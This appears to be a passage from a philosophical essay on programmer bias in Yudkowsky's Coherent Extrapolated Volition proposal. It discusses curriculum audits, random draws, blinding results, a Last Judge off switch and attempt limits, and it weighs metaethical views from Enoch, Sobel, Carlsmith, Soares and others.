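The designers could tell the AI to act on X and leave Y alone, much as Yudkowsky would have it act only where people's wishes cohere.

This rule favours the status quo. Suppose each curriculum independently has an 80% chance of producing a majority for a good change. The chance that all of them do is 41% with four curricula and only 11% with ten, so the AI does less when the audit is more thorough. A single course written by slave owners could have blocked abolition, while slavery would have needed no such unanimous support to continue.

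Some of this caution is deliberate. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the initial dynamic to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" For example, if our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he doesn't think the AI should fill our lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the same text he has second thoughts about putting such rules into the first version. They are meant to restrain the designers, but if they require too much agreement for big changes, people may find it hard to move far from the programmers' initial solution.

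The rule also depends on which curricula the designers include. A parallel problem arises in decision theory for people who can't settle on one set of probabilities. Under a rule called maximality, they prefer an option only if it does better on every probability distribution in a range. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that a slight, arbitrary change in the boundary of that range can take maximality from no verdict to a definite preference.

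The same thing can happen in the audit. The AI would act if a fifth curriculum produced 51% support for X, but not if it produced 49%. The midpoint between the highest and lowest results would move only from 66% to 65%. Rules whose results change gradually are therefore less sensitive to borderline cases, but designers can still influence those results. For example, adding three near-copies of curriculum 4 would raise the average support for Y from 54% to about 61%.

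### Comparing the results with the authors' views

The audit shows that the verdict on Y varies with the curriculum, but it doesn't show whether the verdict shifts towards what the authors want. To test for steering, the auditors need to know the authors' opinions, preferably the ones the authors held before starting work.

Suppose the teams that wrote curricula 1 to 4 rated their own support for Y at 2, 7, 4 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The best-fitting straight line then shows the learners' support rising by about five percentage points for each point in the teams' ratings. The results are also in the same order as the ratings. Four results can come in 24 orders, so a perfect match would occur about 4% of the time even if the teams' views had no connection with the results. The match is therefore suggestive at best. With six teams, a perfect match would occur by chance once in 720 times.

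A real connection could have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the team behind curriculum 4 supports Y because it knows something about calves that the others don't, and it teaches this in its course. A team with the same knowledge and no opinion about Y would have taught the same thing, so the course would meet the no-steering standard. To test this, the auditors could pool everything the four teams know and have each team write a new course from it. If the pattern continued, differences in knowledge would no longer explain it, although the teams might still honestly disagree about which facts matter most.

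This test can't detect the influence of an opinion that all the authors share. Suppose every team rated its support for X at 8. There would be no differences between teams to compare, and the results for X would look stable. But if authors' opinions affected X as strongly as they affected Y, a team that rated X at 2 would have produced about 30 points less support, which would be just under half instead of the average of 79%. The test also can't detect the influence of ignorance that all the teams share, such as not knowing what fish feel.

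### Opposing teams

The best protection against a like-minded group of authors is to recruit people who disagree with them. Opponents could challenge a single course, much as experts from both sides vetted the briefing materials in Dallas, or write their own courses.

A single course that both sides have to approve may leave out facts that embarrass both. Separate courses keep the disagreement visible, but they don't produce one answer, and each team has a reason to persuade instead of teach. Allowing replies helps, but somebody has to decide who replies last.

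Recruiting opponents could also undermine one of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV, which is to avoid giving people today a reason to fight over the initial dynamic. If a movement's chances depended on having its own team of authors, every movement would fight for a place.

Teams that negotiate over a joint course also need to know what happens if they fail to agree. Drawing one team's course out of a hat sounds fair but can be dangerous. In a note added to his restatement in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding this problem in Bostrom's parliament, where delegates negotiate knowing that, without a deal, one of them will become dictator at random. Suppose 1% of the delegates sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would create heaven, the draw is worth

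0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to the other delegates. They would be slightly better off with nothing at all, so the 1% can demand almost everything in return for not risking the draw. Most courses are presumably less extreme than this, but a team that didn't mind doing harm would have the same advantage. A safer fallback is to leave things as they are, which again favours the status quo.

### Drawing a curriculum at random

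A random draw is much more attractive if every procedure it could select is acceptable. The contributor orthonormal, who imagined a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, defends it on this basis and would consider an honest random draw from such procedures "a pretty good outcome overall".

The draw prevents the designers from aiming at a particular result, but the result still depends just as much on the curriculum. If the AI draws one of the four courses in the audit, X passes whichever it draws, while Y has an even chance of passing. Designers who favoured Y couldn't guarantee that it passed, but they could raise its chance to two in three by adding two more courses that support it.

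They would also have to decide whether the AI draws lots once for everybody or separately for each person. Both methods are random and use the same four courses, but the results differ. If the AI draws one course and gives it to everybody, Y passes half the time. If it draws a course for each person, about 54% of a large population will support Y every time, so Y always passes.

A draw also has to be hard to repeat in private. Yudkowsky says he would choose his program's random seeds (numbers that determine how its random parts behave) by rolling thirteen six-sided dice. Designers who used dice to choose a curriculum could publish the list of courses first and then roll in public, so that nobody could secretly roll again.

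### Hiding the results from the designers

Designers who can see the results while they can still change the procedure can bias the outcome without biasing the curriculum. They can fix every error that hurts their side and overlook those that help it. Yudkowsky therefore advises his imaginary al-Qaeda programmers to set up plenty of safeguards and never check whether humanity ends up following Islam. He would rather they keep imagining that Islam triumphs than discover that everyone becomes an atheist and be tempted to meddle.

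In the restatement, Yudkowsky uses his ancient Greeks to illustrate the drawback of this advice. Looking at the result before running the system may horrify them, because it lacks glorious deaths in battle, and tempt them to override it. But if they virtuously refuse to look, a mistake they never noticed may turn their world into paperclips.

Hiding only part of the result would reduce this conflict. Particle physicists sometimes add a secret random number to their measurements and remove it only after finishing the analysis, so that they can't adjust their methods to get the answer they expect. The auditors of the four curricula could likewise hide the names of the proposals and toss a coin to decide whether to report the share in favour or the share against. The designers would learn that one verdict was stable and the other varied by 36 points. They would then know that something needed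 attention, but not which way any course had moved people.

This would miss mistakes that are obvious only from a proposal's content. An unnamed proposal with 99% support looks like a success even if it is to make paperclips. It also can't blind designers who already know where a course is likely to lead, as the al-Qaeda programmers thought they did when they chose medium distance.

### An off switch but no steering wheel

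Someone should probably review the result before an AI acts on it for the whole species. Yudkowsky would let people look only once all they can decide is whether the AI runs. He says the programmers have an absolute duty not to tinker with a running CEV, because that would amount to taking over the world, but they are free to withdraw from the project and shut it down.

The programmers could use the off switch themselves, vote on it as a team, or leave the decision to a Last Judge, someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and return one bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Yudkowsky isn't sure a judge will be necessary, and he warns that setting one up safely is difficult.

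The judge's answer has to be this short because an explanation, such as "too few farms", would steer the next version. In the restatement, Yudkowsky wants the programmers to learn nothing from a refusal except that it happened. He suggests that the judge, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. He also warns that a simulated future could contain things that take over the mind of anyone who looks at them, so the judge might approve the outcome only because it had taken over his mind.

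Even an unharmed judge may stop a good future because it shocks him, as America in 2000 would have shocked people in 1800. Yudkowsky gives a hard case in which an AI extrapolates each infant separately. Because infants don't yet wish to become human adults, the AI might turn them into some quite different kind of mind. The judge would see weeping parents, read sophisticated philosophical arguments that nobody had wronged the infants, and have to decide whether this was a reason to shut down the AI.

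The designers might prefer a judge who understands such things better than anyone alive today, such as an extrapolated version of a wise person. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that this brings back the original problem, because somebody has to specify how to extrapolate the judge. In its main example, the designers want to extrapolate a man called Steve, but a mistaken assumption about what a mind is leads the procedure to extrapolate something that isn't human. The resulting judge is clever enough to realize this and feels that a non-human shouldn't interfere with what humans have started, so it approves everything, including an AI that will do terrible harm to Steve.

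That story is far-fetched, but an ordinary version is easy to imagine. If the judge takes the same course as everybody else and the course omits fish, he won't object to a future that ignores fish. The designers could give him a different education, but they would have to choose it.

Requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of his own extrapolation would not help much and could make matters worse. According to *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, the requirement would screen out any judge who understood what was wrong with the procedure used to extrapolate him. If the main extrapolation had the same fault, this would remove the judges who might have stopped it.

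Designers may also ignore the judge. If he keeps refusing, sensible people might conclude that he is malfunctioning and switch on the AI without him, especially if they fear that a rival team is about to launch something worse. Yudkowsky says that stopping leaves humanity no worse off than before, but in a race it may leave humanity with the rival's AI.

The restatement proposes a further check in case most people, even after extrapolation, would happily allow the mistreatment of artificial minds. Yudkowsky would have the AI extrapolate the project's contributors and let these extrapolated contributors accept or reject what humanity as a whole wants.

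1. If they accept it, the AI carries it out.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power.
3. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

They judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow. They may not ask for changes, and the AI ignores any tactical reason they have for preferring the second version. Still, this gives the people who built and paid for the AI a veto that nobody else has. If the contributors take the same course as everyone else, they will probably share everyone else's blind spots.

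### Three attempts and 1.6 bits

After a refusal, the designers may want to change the procedure and try again. Yudkowsky would allow "at least three tries", but says a team that needs more than three is incompetent, so in practice three is the limit. He equates three tries with "1.6 bits of influence over the future".

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. With b bits one can pick out one of 2ᵇ options, so choosing among k attempts takes log₂ k bits:

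- 3 attempts: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits
- 16 attempts: log₂ 16 = 4 bits

Yudkowsky says designers should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen times. The figure for three attempts leaves out the option of giving up after the last one. Including it makes four possible outcomes, or exactly 2 bits. By the same count, the contributors in the restatement have 1.58 bits, because their votes can lead to the first result, the second result or a shutdown.

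As with the choice of stopping point, more attempts make it easier to get a particular result. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of producing that result, the designers have a 27% chance of seeing it at least once in three attempts and an 81% chance in sixteen.

But bits measure how many options there are, not how much depends on the choice. The Last Judge has only one bit, yet he may decide the future of the species. A designer choosing among sixteen almost identical typefaces for a leaflet has four bits and probably no effect on anyone's values. Yudkowsky's thirteen dice can land in about 13 billion ways, which is 33.6 bits, but they give the designers no influence because nobody can control how they land. His suggestions for further attempts include extrapolating one idealised generic human, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people, instead of humanity. Choosing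 between humanity and either alternative takes only one bit.

Repeated attempts are also risky when nobody is trying to cheat, and a long run of refusals is a reason to distrust the version that finally passes. Yudkowsky warns that if a team needed a dozen tries, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose the judge approves every sound version and catches 90% of flawed ones. If half the team's versions are sound, 91% of those he approves will be sound. If only 1% are sound, the team will need about nine attempts on average to get an approval, and only 9% of the versions he approves will be sound.

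Yudkowsky allows a small automatic search when the first procedure finds nothing that people agree on. The search may look only for coherence, must accept the first adequate result and must not create agreement where there is none. In his example, the search varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders of evaluation. These rules prevent the designers from searching for their own favourite answer. However, if the search also varied the curriculum, it could favour whichever one best made people think alike.

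A limit on attempts also works only if people include every attempt in the count. Designers with a good enough predictor could test 10,000 curricula in private, keep the one whose graduates agreed with them most, and submit it as their first attempt. They would have used log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, while the official count showed that they had used none of their 1.6-bit allowance.

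## Whether there is a correct way to educate someone

Comparing curricula can show that the designers' choices matter, but not which choice was wrong. If Fred opposes the farming proposal when he learns about the hungry winter last, and supports it when he learns about the calf last, auditors can measure the difference without learning which order misled him. Under the correctness standard, they would settle this by comparing each course with e*, the right way of teaching. But this requires e* to exist, and philosophers disagree about whether it does because they disagree about what makes anything good.

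| View | What makes something good | What programmer bias would be |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes | Teaching that leads people away from those facts |
| Subjectivism | The attitudes people would have if properly informed | Influence that doesn't come from the information; if several courses inform people equally well, choosing one partly settles what is good |
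| No settled extrapolation | Nothing beyond how particular people judge the options | Influence that is worse by somebody's standards |

### If there are moral facts to learn

The philosopher David Enoch defends Robust Realism, which Manne and Sobel describe in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* as the view that there are normative truths and facts. Such facts concern what people should do or value, and realists think they hold regardless of what anyone wants. On this view, if the suffering of fish matters, a course that leaves Fred indifferent to it has failed, even if the course was balanced.

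If two teams that teach Fred only truths get opposite answers about fish, a realist would say that at least one answer is mistaken, and so would treat programmer bias as a kind of error. This helps the designers because independent attempts to find a fact can support one another. Suppose four curricula each have a 70% chance of leading people to the truth about fish, and a judge starts with even odds. If the four are independent and all agree, the odds that they are right are 0.7⁴ to 0.3⁴, or about 30 to 1, compared with 7 to 3 if all four copied one textbook.

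Nobody has a list of moral facts for checking the answers people give after they are educated. Designers could test a curriculum on questions they consider settled, such as whether slavery is wrong, much as an engineer tests a thermometer in boiling water. But two curricula could lead people to the expected answers on twenty settled questions and still lead them to different answers about the moral status of fish. And if the designers were wrong about one of the twenty, they would reject a curriculum that led people to the right answer.

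### Enoch's watch

Subjectivists about well-being think that a person's own attitudes make things good for her. Most count only the attitudes she would have if she were better informed. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason for this restriction. Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) sets out this argument and replies to it.

Enoch thinks that informing people before asking what they want makes sense for the same reason as keeping a watch's battery charged. In both cases, there is a right answer that the wishes or the watch might get wrong. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Subjectivists who deny that there is a right answer about what to want should therefore take people's wishes as they are. But then they would have to say that a woman benefits from marrying her high-school sweetheart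 because she desperately wants to, even if the two are incompatible and the marriage is doomed.

Enoch considers three other reasons for preferring informed wishes:

- They give more plausible verdicts. He replies that many different theories could fit the verdicts people want, so a theory needs something else in its favour.
- People already treat them as more reliable. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that we often try to imagine something more fully before trusting our desire for it. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent values to detect.
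- Our ordinary ideas about value are confused, and informed wishes preserve much of what is worth keeping. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't defeat this defence, and Sobel notes that many subjectivists already present their theories in this spirit.

His point about plausible verdicts applies to CEV. Designers who adjusted Fred's education until he rejected slavery would be using their own view of slavery to choose the education. Most people would forgive them for that, but the designers could use the same method to get Fred to accept any other conclusion they felt sure of.

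### Sobel's tasting test

Sobel doubts that subjectivists chose informed wishes in order to rig the answers. Critics usually complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, which would make such wishes hard to use for that purpose. This argument defends philosophers better than designers, because designers might have a machine that predicts those wishes.

His own reason for idealising is that it gives people what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option. If Fred wants something only because he has a false picture of it, then in a sense he doesn't want the thing as it really is. Informing him does help him see facts that were there all along, as Enoch suspects, but these are facts about what the options would be like, so nobody has to assume that one option is already better.

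Sobel compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester could do all this without knowing or caring what the result would be.

Enoch also thinks that subjectivists should start from people's actual wishes, because a good unconnected to those wishes would be alien to the person. Sobel replies that someone who would love butter pecan ice cream if she tried it needn't feel alienated from it, and that it would be odd to refuse a local's advice about restaurants for that reason. Enoch remains unpersuaded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

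If Sobel is right, designers can test a lesson without referring to their own values. The lesson belongs in the course if it gives Fred a more accurate idea of what an option would be like, and the designers should try to cancel its other effects.

Averaging can remove the effect of order on a choice between ice creams. Suppose a woman likes pistachio at 7 out of 10 and vanilla at 6.5, but gives an extra point to whichever she tastes first. Vanilla wins by 7.5 to 7 if she tastes it first, and pistachio wins by 8 to 6.5 if she starts with that. Averaged over the two orders, pistachio scores 7.5 and vanilla 7, which restores the true gap of half a point.

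Averaging works less well for Fred's two lessons about animals, because looking after a calf may change what he cares about, whereas tasting vanilla doesn't change the woman's preferences. Depending on the order of the lessons, Fred ends up giving animals' interests a weight of 0.30 or 0.40. The average is 0.35, exactly the point at which he begins to support the proposal. But he started at 0.40, and there is no reason to think 0.35 is a true weight that the order of the lessons had hidden.

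Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast. In a footnote he recalls that he, Rosati and others had questioned whether anyone could have such a forecast for every possible life. For instance, a person who has kissed many people can no longer find out what another kiss would have been like as her first.

Even a perfect forecast of what the farming proposal would be like for Fred wouldn't tell him how to vote, because most of its effects fall on animals and other people. Sobel's article is about what is good for a person, and he doesn't claim to have settled questions of this kind. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders overlook how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be. Correcting Fred's picture of an option and getting him to care about another creature's life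 certainly seem to be different tasks.

### Better informed but less like Fred

Loeb explains the appeal of full-information theories differently. He thinks they have survived clever counterexamples because they seem to satisfy two powerful intuitions. Roughly, these are that what is good for a person should be able to motivate her, and that someone who knows more can better judge what is good for her. He argues that no single theory can accommodate both intuitions properly and that we should reject full-information theories.

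The two intuitions diverge as Fred's education gets longer. His wishes are still recognisably his own but not very well informed after a day of lessons, whereas after fifty years they may be well informed but no longer appeal to the original Fred. Designers who decide how far to extrapolate are therefore sacrificing some of what one intuition demands to satisfy more of the other. If Loeb is right, no stopping point fully satisfies both, and the designers need some further reason for the stopping point they choose.

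In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions "idealizing subjectivism", the view that what you should value is determined by what an idealised version of you would value. This had been roughly his own best guess about ethics, but he now thinks that, without strong empirical assumptions, it can't supply a privileged standard. He worries about circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

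All three problems arise for Fred. If the designers ask his idealised self how to idealise him, they have to idealise him first. If different courses produce different idealised Freds, the present Fred may not have any feature that determines which one has authority. And if he waits to find out what his idealised self values, he may never make choices that only he can make. It would help most to assume that every reasonable course leads to much the same Fred, but designers worried about programmer bias are trying to establish that very claim.

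In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith concludes that people can't spend forever trying to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions. They have to create themselves, often here and now. He still allows that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give the results of some process.

Suppose Fred could become a monk or a trader depending on how he is educated, and nothing about him settles which. An AI that treats him as a monk makes a choice he might have wanted to make himself, even though it hasn't misread him. Yudkowsky's rule of leaving options open where the extrapolation diverges fits this case well, provided the procedure tries enough curricula to find both outcomes.

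### What "neutral" could mean

Some people in AI alignment are more hopeful that all reasonable procedures lead to the same result. Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, argues that a small group may have to use powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe, but should then leave the question of how the future goes to a process that allows moral growth, since it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had locked in their values. He reports that alignment researchers regularly talk of a "path-independent attractor-well", an outcome that any team doing the work properly would reach, whoever was on it and whatever route it took. He guesses that extrapolating him alone would give almost the same result as extrapolating all of humanity, for example because his extrapolated self would decide to consult everyone else.

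One commenter replies that "there is no neutral procedure" for letting values evolve, and that anyone who picks a good one influences it. The commenter is mainly concerned that designers could extrapolate the same people's values in many ways. Some may be about equally good, like a favourite beef stew and a thirty-course modernist meal. Others are bad, such as exposing people to extreme stimuli during the extrapolation. The commenter doesn't find the lack of neutrality alarming and thinks people can accept it.

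A defender of the post distinguishes two senses of "neutral". The defender agrees that no procedure is neutral in the sense of "not value-laden". But "neutral" can also mean "not arbitrary from a human point of view", and the defender considers it an open empirical question how many arbitrary decisions CEV needs. The defender guesses that high-stakes moral questions involve few or none, and expects people to largely converge on whether slavery is wrong. They don't need to converge on chocolate or vanilla, because everyone can have the flavour they like. The defender also cites the similarity of human brains and the moral agreement people have already reached.

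The defender compares moral uncertainty to uncertainty about the rules of chess, which people can get wrong. The critic replies that anyone unsure of a chess rule can look it up, but someone unsure whether to care about fish suffering could learn everything about fish and still not know.

Another commenter objects that the critic dismissed moral realism too quickly. Some realists think goodness is like health, which depends on the kind of creature but which scientists can still investigate. They believe there is a neutral process for discovering what is good. But the commenter adds that few of them expect to find one best life, because many combinations of goods may be equally worthwhile. So even if these realists are right, there may be no single e*. Two courses could lead Fred to equally good lives, and the designers would still decide which life he got, even if they made no mistake.

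### Whether "not arbitrary" is enough

Requiring choices to be non-arbitrary from a human point of view excludes a designer's private tastes. If a course trained people to want volcano lairs because one designer likes them, nobody else would have a reason to accept it. Soares's defender describes the post's aim in a similar way, as avoiding favouring the operators' current values over everyone else's.

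But there can be good reasons for each of two rival choices, as with Baum's question of whether people should reflect alone or in groups, and the two choices may give different answers. Good reasons would remove programmer bias only if they ruled out every alternative that changes the result.

Let H be the set of curricula that no good human reason rules out. The defender needs V(p, e) to give the same answer to each high-stakes question, whichever e in H is used. This is the invariance standard again, with human reasons determining which curricula are admissible. Even one arbitrary choice can violate it. If a procedure involves ten yes-or-no choices and good reasons settle nine, two curricula remain, and one may lead people to protect fish while the other doesn't.

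People also disagree about which reasons are good. The defender expects devout Catholics and hedonic utilitarians (who think that only pleasure and pain matter) to agree after enough reflection, on the grounds that Catholicism is false and a mind has to avoid certain simple truths to keep believing it. Catholic designers could say the same about atheism. Catholic and atheist designers could both justify their lessons on religion to themselves and to many other people. At most one group is right about God, but we can't tell which by asking whose lessons are "not arbitrary from a human point of view".

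Existing moral agreement is some evidence for convergence, but it is weaker than it seems. People came to agree about slavery while reading one another's books, trading with one another and sometimes conquering one another, so their agreement is closer to the result of one shared education than of many independent ones.

People also can't settle every question on which they fail to converge by letting each person live as he likes. If Fred thinks fish matter and his neighbour doesn't, this policy decides the question in the neighbour's favour, since he can treat his own fish as if they don't matter.

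### The part that designers can check

Kazeev and Phan favour standards that depend less on what people would want, such as accuracy, which depends on the world. They describe CEV as "volitional all the way down" because its test of correctness is still what humanity would want. They point out that extrapolation presupposes accuracy, since people can't come to "know more" by learning falsehoods, and that people can check accuracy today but can't check the output of CEV.

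One method they recommend is to score forecasts. Suppose an AI teacher estimates that a reservoir has a 70% chance of silting up within ten years. Its score is the square of the gap between the probability it states and what happens, counting 1 if the reservoir silts up and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If it tells Fred 70%, its expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If it exaggerates and tells him 90%, its expected score is

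0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

A teacher trained on such scores does best by reporting its actual estimate, even if Fred would find a more confident one more impressive.

This gives designers part of a correct curriculum, whichever view of value is true. If a course reaches its result only by teaching falsehoods or overstating what is known, they can reject it without first deciding what Fred ought to value. Kazeev and Phan grant that relying on external benchmarks is itself a choice rooted in a tradition, but answer that accuracy, unlike views about gender roles, doesn't change when the population's preferences do.

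Kazeev and Phan also see some value in asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, though they warn that people's existing beliefs can distort the answers. Fred might answer that he would want clean water even if there were no spirit in the river, which would give the designers some guidance on how to translate his wish.

Accuracy still doesn't determine what an education is for. Kazeev and Phan note that one could score an educational recommendation on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and that choosing between such goals is a legitimate value tradeoff when people disagree about them. A course that doubled Fred's income but left him dependent on his teachers would score well on earnings and badly on autonomy, even if every lesson in it were true. Kazeev and Phan claim objectivity only for means, not ends, so their standards can rule out a course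 without establishing that another is the only right one.

### If people share no hidden goal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that humanity has a common goal to extrapolate, and regard CEV as perhaps the most perfect statement of the idea that it does. They take CEV to imply that people disagree only because they have misunderstood something, lack time to think, or have impulses that their best selves would reject. In their view, people can disagree fundamentally about values and still live together, because norms, courts and legislatures keep their conflicts under control.

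This is somewhat unfair to CEV, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to act only where people's wishes cohere and accepts that they may not. In his story about the al-Qaeda programmers, the fundamentalists and an atheist agree on a procedure, which the programmers still expect to lead everyone to Islam. Leibo and colleagues instead take the story to show the two sides discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition.

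Their argument about reasoning is harder to answer. They deny that there is one correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts. Communities have their own norms about which arguments are acceptable. People also keep inventing new forms of argument and new ways to defend what they already wanted to believe, and outsiders who can't assess the arguments can't tell one from the other. Many communities, for instance, won't base present decisions on long chains of hypotheticals, partly because such arguments can conceal self-interest.

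Before Fred can benefit from hearing more arguments, somebody has to teach him which kinds to trust. CEV is itself a long chain of hypotheticals, so Fred may accept his own extrapolation if his teacher encourages him to follow abstract arguments wherever they lead, and reject it if his teacher warns him against them. Both lessons have some merit, and checking Fred's facts wouldn't show which teacher was right.

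Leibo and colleagues prefer many AI systems that different communities can customise over one system with a single standard for everybody. Fred's band could then do much of the teaching, and no single group of designers would supply everyone's curriculum. But they acknowledge that any shared system embeds choices that some groups would have made differently, and communities that fish in the same river can't each have their own policy on whether to empty it. They also accept that a community's sense of what is appropriate can be morally abhorrent, as it was in slave-owning societies. If designers defer to Fred's band to avoid imposing their own values on it, the band is still free to impose its values on Fred.
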